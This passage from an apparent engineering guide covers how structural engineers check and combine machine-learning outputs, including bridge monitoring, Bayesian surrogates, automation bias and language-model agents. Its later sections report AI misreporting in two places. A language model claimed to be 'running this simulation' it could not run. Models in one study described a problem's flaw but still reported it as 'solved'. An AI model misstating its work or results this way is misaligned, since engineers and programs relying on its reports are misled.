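| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it | +4 | −240 |
| Repair it | −90 | −91 |

Suppose the monitoring data give a 30% probability that the bridge has early damage and a 70% probability that it is sound. Leaving it has an expected result of −69 and repairing it −90, so without more information the owner should leave it. A perfect inspection would let the owner repair the bridge only if it is damaged, for an expected result of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−91) ≈ −24. The inspection is therefore worth 69 − 24 = 45, which is more than it costs.

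| Probability of early damage | Leave it | Repair it | Value of a perfect inspection | Best course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −8 | −90 | 7 | Leave it |
| 30% | −69 | −90 | 45 | Inspect |
| 80% | −191 | −90 | 19 | Repair it |

With these costs, a perfect inspection is worth its cost when the probability of damage is between about 20% and 68%. Outside that range, the result is unlikely to change the decision. The range depends heavily on the cost of advanced damage, which an engineer has to supply. If that cost were €10 million instead of €1 million, an inspection would be worthwhile from a probability of about 1.5%.

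The estimated probability of damage also has to be reliable. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) combines models of temperature, deterioration and maintenance decisions to estimate what a monitoring system is worth. The same researchers had found earlier that failing to account properly for the weather can seriously impair decisions based on monitoring. Mistaking the effects of frost for damage would raise the estimated probability for a sound bridge, leading the owner to pay for an inspection or even a needless repair.

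An owner may also need to restrict or close the bridge until the inspector arrives. If the chance of collapse during the wait is 1 in 500 and the loss would be €50 million, the expected loss is €100,000. A weight limit that costs €20,000 and removes most of that risk is then worth imposing, but a full closure at €300,000 is not. Many engineers would still close the bridge if they could not explain the readings, because the 1 in 500 figure is a guess and a collapse could kill people.

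### Active learning and unreliable inspectors

An inspection also provides a label for the model. In active learning, an algorithm selects which readings an expert should label, so that the model learns from as few labels as possible. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, the algorithm triggered an inspection whenever the inspection's value exceeded its cost, and the model was retrained after each one. The team used half of the 3,932 Z24 observations for training and half for testing. The model started with about six labelled readings, and the team repeated the trial 1,000 times with different starting sets.

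Decisions improved faster with these chosen labels than with the same number of random ones, but after many inspections the decisions slowly got worse. The algorithm had selected mostly borderline readings for labelling, so its training data no longer resembled the bridge's ordinary behaviour. In a similar trial on artificial data, about 60% of the labels came from one of the four states. The team reduced the problem by switching to a type of model that learns only the boundaries between states. An owner could also add a few inspections at random times, which cost more but show how the bridge usually behaves.

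*Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) notes that when an algorithm working on live data does not request a label, that label is lost. Nobody can later inspect a bridge in the condition it was in when the reading was taken. If an engineer thinks a reading is odd, she should send someone to inspect the bridge even when the algorithm has not requested a label.

No inspector took part in the Z24 trial. The labels came from the known dates of the damage, and the algorithm treated every label as correct. Suppose that an inspector detects early damage 65% of the time, the average rate for cracks at Purdue, and reports damage on 10% of sound bridges. At a 30% probability of damage, the inspection is worth 23 instead of 45, which is less than its cost of 30. Inspection is worth its cost only when the probability of damage is about 37–40%, compared with 20–68% for a perfect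 inspector. An algorithm that assumes perfect inspectors would therefore order some inspections that cost more than they are worth.

Inspection errors also enter the training data. If this inspector reports no damage, there is still a 14% chance that the bridge is damaged, but the algorithm records it as sound. The algorithm requests labels for borderline readings, where a wrong label can shift the boundary most. Hughes and colleagues note that a model of inspection errors could relax the assumption of perfect information. The bridge would then be labelled with a 14% probability of damage, and that label would influence the model less. The owner could also pay for a better test. At the same starting probability, a test that detects 95% of early damage and gives false calls on 2% of sound bridges would be worth €41,000, so it would be a better purchase at €40,000 than the unreliable inspection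 at €30,000.

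## Checking what a model returns

Engineers need to check a machine-learning model's output because the model returns a number even when it isn't suited to the case. An inspection can cost tens of thousands of euros, but an engineer can test the output at her desk, often within minutes. This table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
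| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the case within the range of validity? | Unusual inputs and unusual combinations of them | Anything that is not an input, such as fire damage |
| Do units, equilibrium and limiting cases hold? | Conversion slips, missing loads, formulas that break down at extremes | A wrong strength in a consistent calculation |
| Does a hand calculation agree in size? | Errors of a factor of two or more | Errors of 20 or 30% |
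| Does the output move the right way when an input changes? | Effects with the wrong sign | Effects with the right sign and the wrong size |
| Does an independent method agree? | Mistakes in the method or the code | A misread value that went into both |

### The checks in order

To test the range of validity, the engineer first compares each input with the lowest and highest values in the training data. She then has to test the combination. For two inputs, let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from the training averages in standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between them. The Mahalanobis distance d measures how unusual the pair is:

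d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose span and slab thickness have a correlation of 0.9 in a database of bridges. A bridge whose span and slab thickness are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance, d, of about 1.5. If the span is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the slab thickness is 1.5 below, d is about 6.7, although neither value is rare by itself. With roughly normal data, only 1% of bridges have a d above 3, so the engineer should not rely on the model for this second bridge.

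A formula quoted by Naser (2025), in *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models*, shows what units and limiting cases can reveal. A program searched for an expression that fitted a database of more than 1,200 tests on steel tubes filled with concrete. For a circular column under a central load it found

P = |0.00439 D t f_y + 0.000727 t D² + 0.000727 f_c D² − 1.38×10⁻⁵ D L f_c − 3.71×10⁻⁷ D t L f_y|.

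D is the diameter, t the wall thickness, L the effective length, and f_y and f_c the strengths of the steel and concrete. With lengths in millimetres and strengths in MPa, the capacity P is in kilonewtons. The second term includes neither strength, so for a tube 300 mm in diameter with a 6 mm wall, the formula gives a capacity of 393 kN even if both materials have zero strength.

The formula has a worse problem with long columns. With 350 MPa steel and 40 MPa concrete, the predicted capacity falls from about 4,580 kN at 3 m to 1,780 kN at 10 m and almost nothing at 14.5 m. Beyond that length, the sum inside the absolute value bars is negative, and taking the absolute value makes it positive. A 20 m column therefore appears to carry 2,210 kN, while Euler's buckling formula gives roughly 450 kN. The formula may work well for ordinary columns, and nobody would normally build one this slender,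 but a program searching thousands of designs for the cheapest could select it. The paper also presents the formula as more accurate than three design codes, but its own figures show a mean error of 232 for the formula and 194 for Eurocode 4, the European code.

Checking equilibrium is equally quick. In a beam under a uniform load w over a span L, the midspan moment plus the average of the two support moments equals wL²/8. For 50 kN/m over 10 m, that is 625 kNm. If a model returns 400 and 350 kNm at the supports and 150 kNm at midspan, the midspan moment plus the average support moment is only 525 kNm, so the three values cannot all be right. This check can't be done if a learned model returns only a safety factor, which is a good reason to ask its developers for moments and reactions too.

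A hand calculation needs the right simplification. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, demonstrate their system on a slender steel column, and it returns a failure probability of 0.0039. The average buckling load is

π²EI/L² = π² × 2×10⁸ × 8.33×10⁻⁶ / 3² ≈ 1,827 kN.

(Someone who left the steel's stiffness in MPa would get 1.8 kN and notice at once.) The load on the column has a mean of 1,000 kN and a standard deviation of 200 kN, and follows a Gumbel distribution, which engineers often use for yearly maxima. If the buckling load is fixed at its average, the chance that the load exceeds it is

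1 − exp(−exp(−(1,827 − 910)/156)) ≈ 0.0028,

where 910 and 156 kN are the Gumbel distribution's location and scale. That is close enough to 0.0039, since the full analysis also lets the column's strength vary. With a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, the answer would have been 0.00002, some 200 times lower than the system's. An engineer who got that figure might have rejected a correct result.

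Next, the engineer changes one input at a time and watches the output. Lengthening the column in steps would have exposed the upturn beyond 14.5 m. She has to know which way the output should move, which is not always obvious. A thicker slab is stronger but also heavier, so it could raise or lower a bridge's safety factor. Adding steel where the bridge bends most, however, should not lower the safety factor for bending.

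A method used as an independent check should share as little as possible with the method it checks. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) compared its calculation program with textbook beam formulas, matching them to within 1%, and with separate models in the commercial program ANSYS, matching them to within 2 to 3%. It then rebuilt eight of the ten cases in third-party software to confirm the reference values. Agreement between two machine-learning models trained on the same tests is much weaker evidence, because their errors are likely to be correlated.

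### The Swiss model for frame bridges

Swiss Federal Railways owns many reinforced-concrete frame bridges, in which the deck and walls form one rigid piece. Engineers usually assess such a bridge with a simple, cautious calculation. If the bridge fails this check, they can order a nonlinear finite-element analysis, which often shows that the bridge is stronger than the simple calculation suggested. This analysis takes a lot of expert time, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will help. *Bayesian Surrogates for Risk-Aware Pre-Assessment of Aging Bridge Portfolios* (Kuhn, Bischof and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that predicts the result of the finite-element analysis.

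The inputs describe a bridge's geometry, materials and loading. The network predicts three compliance factors for each bridge, one for shear and two for bending (the concrete and the reinforcing steel). Each factor is the lowest ratio of resistance to demand anywhere in the bridge, so a value of 1 or more meets the code. The team set the input ranges using the railway's inventory and advice from experts, then ran about 11,000 simulations, each taking around 25 minutes. They concentrated the later runs on bridges with factors near 1, where a small error can change whether the bridge is predicted to meet the code.

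The network is Bayesian, so each of its weights has a distribution. Running it 1,000 times with different weights gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ. The raw ranges were too narrow, so the team multiplied σ by a constant κ for each factor. The errors below are for bridges with factors between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Factor | Typical error | Average percentage error | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
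| Bending, steel | 0.10 | 4.8% | 1.3 |
| Bending, concrete | 0.40 | 37.5% | 1.7 |
| Shear | 0.60 | 46.7% | 2.8 |

The network predicts steel well but shear poorly. Its typical shear error is 0.60, whereas answering 1.0 for every bridge in this band would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The comparison is harsh, because the constant answer relies on knowing in advance that a bridge lies in the band, information the network does not have, and because a constant answer cannot rank bridges. Kuhn and colleagues explain that shear is hard to predict because abrupt local effects govern it.

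The ranking takes account of this uncertainty. A bridge is red if μ is below 1, and an engineer should analyse it in detail first. It is green, with no further analysis for now, if

μ − 2κσ ≥ 1.

Anything in between is orange, and the team recommends a refined analysis. For a predicted factor of 1.15 with a σ of 0.05, the steel calculation gives 1.15 − 2 × 1.3 × 0.05 = 1.02, which is green, and the shear calculation gives 1.15 − 2 × 2.8 × 0.05 = 0.87, which is orange. If the ranges are right and the errors are normally distributed, a factor that only just qualifies as green has about a 2% chance of actually being below 1. That figure is less certain for shear because the errors are less close to normal.

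The team tried the model on a railway underpass. It indicated a possible shear problem from basic dimensions alone, but with a wide range. The range narrowed with full details, and the model rated the bridge orange because of shear. A refined analysis then showed that the bridge met the code, whereas the simple calculation would have led to strengthening. The railway estimated that this saved about $370,000. But the saving came from the refined analysis, which an experienced engineer might have ordered without the model, so this one success is weak evidence of how often the model's ranking is right.

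All these errors are measured against simulations. If the finite-element method overestimates the shear strength of some detail, the network will too, and testing it on held-out simulated data will not reveal the error. ETH Zurich's *Artificial intelligence helps with the design and maintenance of bridges* introduces the project with the bridge collapses at Genoa in 2018 and Dresden in 2024, which it attributes to undetected damage from ageing. A model that works from a bridge's dimensions and materials can account for such damage only if someone has found it and changed the inputs. The university calls the model an initial prototype and plans next to make it usable for the railway's own engineers.

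### Bridges that nobody checks

Suppose an owner uses a model to screen 1,000 bridges, of which 20 are deficient. The model flags 95% of deficient bridges (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of sound bridges unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deficient | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged bridges are deficient, so the engineers who review them will mostly find nothing wrong and may start to expect that. The review still removes 98 false alarms with modest effort. But if engineers review only flagged bridges, they will miss the deficient bridge among the other 883.

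The owner's records will also make the model look better than it is. Every deficient bridge found will be one the model flagged, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% even if it flagged only ten of the 20 deficient bridges. Retraining the model on these records would teach it to classify the bridges it misses as sound.

The remedy, as with welds that inspectors called sound, is to give a random sample of the unflagged bridges the same full review. With 100 reviews, the chance of finding the one missed bridge is only 11%, so the audit is mainly a test of the model. If the model's sensitivity were 50%, ten deficient bridges would be unflagged, and 100 random reviews would find at least one of them about 70% of the time. With 200 reviews, the chance rises to 92%. Even if 100 reviews find nothing, as many as 24 of the 883 unflagged bridges could still be deficient. The owner can repeat the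 audit each year with new bridges. It also makes sense to review unflagged bridges that came close to the threshold or have a large Mahalanobis distance, but not in place of the random ones, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence for a bridge that looks ordinary.

### Automation bias and anchoring

These checks depend on people being willing to disagree with the model. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

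Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested computer-aided pathology and found that the aid improved performance overall, while automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment measured only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. It did not test whether people miss problems that a system fails to flag, which is the risk for an engineer with 883 unflagged bridges.

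None of these people were structural engineers, so the percentages do not apply directly to structural engineering. The result about effort probably does, because an engineer can accept a compliance factor with a click but may need a day of calculation to dispute it.

Anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen, can distort a hand calculation without the engineer noticing. At Ballina, the best hand calculation gave 194 kN, but a choice of soil strength that looked defensible could double it. An engineer who has just read "400 kN" on a screen can easily choose such a strength and then report that her check agrees with the model. Software developers who had seen a deliberately high or low productivity figure shifted their estimates of their own productivity strongly towards it. A workshop on such biases reduced the effect by only about 40%. Having the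 engineer write down her estimate and its assumptions before seeing the model's result, as in an elicitation, is more reliable.

A firm can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors. If a manager slips 20 outputs with known errors into a year's work and reviewers catch 12, their detection rate is probably between 40 and 80%. The manager has to keep a list of the planted errors and withdraw every one before anyone builds from it.

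### What explanations can and cannot do

Many learned models come with a program that explains a prediction by listing how much each input contributed to it. Experiments are needed to test whether these explanations help people spot wrong predictions. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 55% with them. The explanations have increased trust in both, and slightly more in the wrong predictions. They help only if reviewers accept fewer wrong predictions without a similar fall in their acceptance of correct ones.

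The evidence so far is indirect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or experts working outside their normal field. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of task. This suggests that knowledge and a reason to care protect people from the bias, but it does not show that the explanations did.

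Equally accurate models can also give contradictory explanations. Imagine a database in which every slab's thickness h is one-twentieth of its span L, and the deflection in millimetres equals the span in metres. Three models fit these data perfectly:

- deflection = L
- deflection = 20h
- deflection = 2L − 20h

When the slab of a 10 m bridge is thickened from 0.5 to 0.6 m, the first model still predicts a deflection of 10 mm, while the second model's prediction rises to 12 mm and the third's falls to 8 mm. Only the third agrees with mechanics. Changing one input at a time reveals this difference, which the models' accuracy on the database could not.

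Even a single model can have conflicting explanations. Naser trained one on fire tests of reinforced-concrete columns and explained its predictions with two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. For one column, the methods gave some inputs opposite signs. This can happen because SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the average one, whereas LIME fits a simple model, such as a straight line, to the predictions for similar cases. If a concrete mix has less water than average, for example, both signs are correct. SHAP's is positive because the low water content makes the mix stronger than the average one, and LIME's is negative because adding water would weaken it.

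Naser recommends checking explanations against known mechanics, but this depends on how well the checker understands mechanics. The paper lists as unrealistic a finding that a more off-centre load appears to reduce a column's fire resistance. Such a load bends the column, though, and most engineers would expect it to fail sooner. In the Swiss model, explanations help an engineer decide which missing detail to look up next to narrow the range. This use is safer because a poor explanation only wastes an hour in the archive.

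### Language models that run analyses

Language models can now build a structural analysis from a written description, run it in ordinary engineering software and report the result. Early in 2026, they often failed to build the analysis correctly. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 79% on 20 frame problems in the open-source program OpenSees but failed every one in the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS, according to *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026). In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on ten three-dimensional frames in SAP2000. Many of these failures were harmless because a script with a syntax error produces no result that anyone could misuse. In the OpenSees test, every Gemini script that ran gave correct internal forces.

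An analysis that runs and returns a wrong number is more dangerous. The system that Jeon and colleagues built has language models set up the problem and write the code, while a conventional solver calculates the failure probability. It stops for the user at four points:

1. when the description lacks something the analysis needs
2. to confirm the type of method
3. to choose a specific method, if the problem calls for an advanced one
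4. after a quick first analysis, to offer a more accurate one

On 20 problems, the median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when the same language model answered directly. One direct answer referred to "running this simulation", although the model had no way to run anything.

For a bridge girder, however, the system returned a reliability index β of 3.03 when the reference was 2.00. Engineers calculate β from the probability of failure, and a higher value means a safer structure, so the error made failure look about 19 times less likely than it is. The system had chosen a fast method that treats the boundary between safe and failed states as flat, but this girder's boundary was strongly curved. An independent check using 1,000 random trials would have exposed the error in seconds, because the girder should fail about once if the system is right and about 23 times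 if the reference is right.

A user could have caught this at two of the pauses, but only by knowing that the fast method is unsafe for curved boundaries, and the system is meant for people without that training. The benchmark did not use the offer of a more accurate analysis, so it did not test whether users would accept it when they need it. The language models were also small and ran on local computers. For a critical structure, running a second method automatically seems safer than asking the user.

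In *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling*, Duangsano, Chao and colleagues (2026) built the second check into the system. Their language models construct tunnel models for 12 problems in Bangkok clay using PLAXIS 3D, a finite-element program for soil. A separate verifying model recalculates every conversion from the original specification and blocks the analysis if anything differs. It may not reuse the builder's conversion code, because it would then miss any bug in that code. The full system built all 12 models in an average of 6.1 minutes each, compared with 24.6 minutes by hand. It built none without its 15 files of written instructions on Bangkok soil and tunnelling practice.

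Across the variants the team tested, the maximum settlement in 83 of 86 solved cases was within about 1% of the value from an expert's hand-built model. The three exceptions each came from a value misread at the start. An engineer's time is therefore best spent checking the inputs against the original documents. The 1% figure compares two models of the same specification, and the ground could still settle quite differently from both.

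She can also check the size of the answer. The settlement above a tunnel follows a bell-shaped curve, whose maximum is

S_max = V / (2.5 i),

where V is the volume of the settlement trough per metre of tunnel and i, the distance from the centre line to the steepest part of the curve, is 0.4 to 0.6 times the tunnel's depth in clay. For a 6 m tunnel at a depth of 20 m that loses 1% of its volume, V is 0.28 m³ and the settlement should be between 9 and 14 mm. An output of 110 mm would point to a misplaced decimal. A misread soil stiffness that changed 11 mm to 13 would pass.

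### When the error is in the question

Sometimes the problem an engineer gives a model contains a mistake. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was impossible because one value or assumption had been changed. They did not warn the models that some problems were impossible, but asked them to finish with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that were better at solving valid problems were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 7 of the 30 impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

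Three other recent models missed 12 of 90 between them. In 11 of those replies, the model described the flaw and answered a corrected version of the problem, but still reported "solved". Most concerned a beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull. The calculation shows one end lifting by 3.49 mm, but in the problem a gauge there measured 2.84 mm downwards. The models disregarded the gauge reading, which would be a mistake on a real site because the reading may be the first evidence that the assumed loads or supports are wrong. An engineer who reads the whole reply will see the contradiction, but the numbers will still be passed on if a program reads only the status.

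Replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" in the prompt, and asking for the type of defect and a reason, raised Claude Opus 5's rejections from 12 to 30 and Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. However, three of the four models tested this way then solved fewer of the valid problems. Opus 5's results also varied between runs with the original prompt. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in earlier runs, compared with 12 in this one. A firm that relies on a model to catch bad inputs should keep its own set of impossible problems and test the model on them regularly, even if nothing seems to have changed.

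Yang and Wang planted the errors in their study. Evidence on people's unintentional errors comes from outside engineering. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of statistical analyses caught technical errors that human reviewers often overlooked, but were worse at criticism that needs knowledge of the subject. The AI and human reviewers found largely different problems. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a laboratory, where the AI agents often traced faults through code and logs and the person checked whether results made physical sense. An engineer can therefore ask a language model to look for slips in her own calculations, including any she is using to check another model.

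## Deciding when the engineer and the model disagree

Suppose an engineer predicts that a new embankment will settle 100 mm, and a machine-learning model predicts 140 mm. Each prediction has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 mm, and a water main under the embankment can tolerate 150 mm of settlement. The engineer has run the usual checks and found no mistake in either prediction. She could use any of five rules to resolve the disagreement.

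| Rule | When it suits | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the two | Both are about equally accurate and tend to make different errors | Can bury a mistake in one of them |
| Let the model decide within set limits | There are many similar cases, and the model has proved more accurate than engineers on them | Errors that nobody looks for, and audits to find them |
| Let the engineer override, with written reasons | She knows something relevant that the model's inputs leave out | Some overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one |
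| Take the safer answer | An unsafe error costs far more than a needless precaution | Needless precautions |
| Get more data | The result could change the decision | Fees and delay |

### Averaging two estimates

Let the two estimates have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. If neither is biased, the most accurate weighted average gives the first estimate the weight

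w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second the weight 1 − w. The variance of the result is

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

When both standard deviations equal σ, each estimate gets a weight of one half, and the pooled standard deviation is

σ √((1 + ρ) / 2).

For the embankment, the pooled estimate is 120 mm. Its standard deviation is 14 mm if the errors are independent and 19 mm if their correlation is 0.8. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of damaging the main depends heavily on which correlation the engineer assumes.

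| Assumption | Settlement (mm) | Chance of exceeding 150 mm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the engineer's estimate alone | 100 ± 20 | 0.6% |
| Average, independent errors | 120 ± 14 | 1.7% |
| Average, correlation of 0.8 | 120 ± 19 | 5.7% |
| One of the two is right, with even odds | 100 ± 20 or 140 ± 20 | 16% |
| Use the model's estimate alone | 140 ± 20 | 31% |

The fourth row applies when the disagreement is about a fact. For example, the engineer may have assumed that a soft layer stops short of the embankment, while the model's prediction is based on the layer continuing beneath it. The true settlement will then be close to one prediction or the other, and the average of 120 mm would be wrong in either case. Drilling a borehole to check for the layer would be more useful than combining the predictions with a formula.

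A correlation of 0.8 between the engineer's and the model's errors is plausible when the model learned from engineers' own work. A model trained on inspectors' ratings or crack labels picks up the inspectors' biases and oversights. Shared inputs, such as a clay strength calculated with the wrong cone factor, have the same effect. At a correlation of 0.8, 80% of the variance in each prediction's error comes from a shared source. In this case the shared error is about 18 mm and the separate error about 9 mm, and averaging the two predictions reduces only the separate part.

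An analyst can estimate the correlation from past projects that have both predictions and the measured result on file. With twenty projects and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% range is roughly 0.55 to 0.92. This is precise enough to use, because the chance of exceeding 150 mm only varies from 4.4% to 6.3% across that range. Assuming zero correlation would be a more serious mistake than using an imprecise estimate.

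The general formula can also give a result that looks absurd. If the model's standard deviation were 30 mm instead of 20 mm and the correlation still 0.8, the model's weight would be −0.24 and the pooled estimate 91 mm, below both predictions. The weaker estimate gets a negative weight whenever ρ exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. This is correct in principle, because the weaker estimate is then useful mainly as an indication of the error the two share. But in practice nobody knows the correlation well enough to rely on a negative weight, and the engineer should use the better estimate alone.

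The pooled standard deviation doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are, so the engineer should check the gap separately. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If the errors are independent, this is 28 mm, and a gap of 40 mm is unremarkable. If their correlation is 0.8, it is under 13 mm, and a gap of 40 mm should occur only about once in 600 cases. An engineer who thinks the correlation is that high should therefore suspect that one of the predictions contains a mistake, or that one of the ± 20 mm figures is too small, and look for the problem before averaging the estimates.

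### Whether pairs beat their better member

Engineers seldom use a formula to combine their judgement with a model's. They consider the model's answer and adjust their own. The best evidence on how well professionals do this comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the system never saw. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists.

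The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their assessments towards them and took slightly longer, but were no more accurate on average. Having the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did not combine the system's predictions with their own judgement well. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided assessment with the system's prediction did better than either alone. It had an 88% chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above one without it, compared with 85% for the system alone.

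To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise their beliefs:

ln(final odds) = b × ln(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × ln(own odds).

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. Someone who uses Bayes' theorem correctly has a weight of 1 on both the evidence (b) and the prior odds (d). The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the system's evidence far too little weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks a condition has a 20% chance of being present, independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 ought to raise her estimate to 71%, but with these weights it rises only to 35%.

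If underweighting had been their only mistake, the radiologists would have done somewhat better with the system than without it. But they also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The system analyses the same shadow and gives 30%, which is above the usual rate for the condition. Taken alone, 30% is evidence of disease, but a radiologist who has already allowed for the shadow may need to lower her estimate. When the system's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them. Assistance did harm in this uncertain range and helped when the system gave a condition a very low probability, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

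Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* to see who gained from the system. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better calibrated in this sense gained an extra 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, about as much as the average gain across all the findings Martin counted. The effect is small and was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses, but it gives firms another reason to test their engineers' calibration with questions like Cooke's.

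Other professions show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations. The pairs did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever member was better alone. Which member was stronger made a great difference:

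- where people were better alone, the pair beat both members, by 0.46 over the better one
- where the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of it by 0.54

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with similar participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

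The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Pairs again beat people alone (by 0.53) and again fell short of the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had tested the AI alone, so most of the results can't be used to tell whether the person added anything. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was between studies, so the cause could be something else. The agents may also have made extraction errors, which the team checked for in only 30 papers at each stage.

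Pooling separate judgements seems to work better than showing people the machine's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed people or models alone, because the two made different errors. This fits the formula, in which averaging is worthwhile when the correlation is low.

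These results apply best to tasks in which the engineer and the model look at the same evidence, such as marking cracks on photographs. An inspector who sees a detector's score for a faint line is much like the radiologist with the shadow. The results apply less well to foundation design, where the engineer may have walked the site and so, like the radiologist with the clinical history, have evidence the model lacks. Most of the experiments also involved many short, similar cases, while an engineer may spend weeks on one. The sizes of the effects should therefore not be applied to engineering. Trials in engineering should still use the same experimental design, because none of the trials of crack detectors with inspectors has yet shown whether the pair beats the detector alone.

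### Letting the model decide

The argument for leaving some decisions to a formula is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical predictions. The statistical predictions were as good or better in almost every study. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, cites a later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which the formula did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

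The psychologist Robyn Dawes explained the result by arguing that people are good at choosing which factors to look at and knowing which way each one affects the answer, but poor at combining them into one answer. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes an experiment in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features the doctors had recorded did. A bridge owner could try the same approach by having inspectors record crack lengths, section loss and hollow areas, then using a formula to combine them into a rating.

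The formula can be simple. When Dawes predicted how well graduate students would do from three facts in their applications, a fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the students' later ratings, and adding the three facts with equal weights gave 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, though that figure comes from only 23 students. Fitted weights are unreliable in small samples, and Dawes advises having 15 to 20 cases for each input before preferring them to equal weights. The slope-failure model later applied to Network Rail's clay cuttings had 66 training cases for six inputs, or 11 per input, so a score with equal weights would have been a worthwhile comparison.

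Dawes found no study in which experts beat statistical methods when both used the same recorded information. Engineers often have information that was never recorded, so this result supports letting a model decide only where its inputs cover nearly everything relevant. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Screening thousands of standard culverts could meet these requirements, but choosing the foundation for a single large bridge does not.

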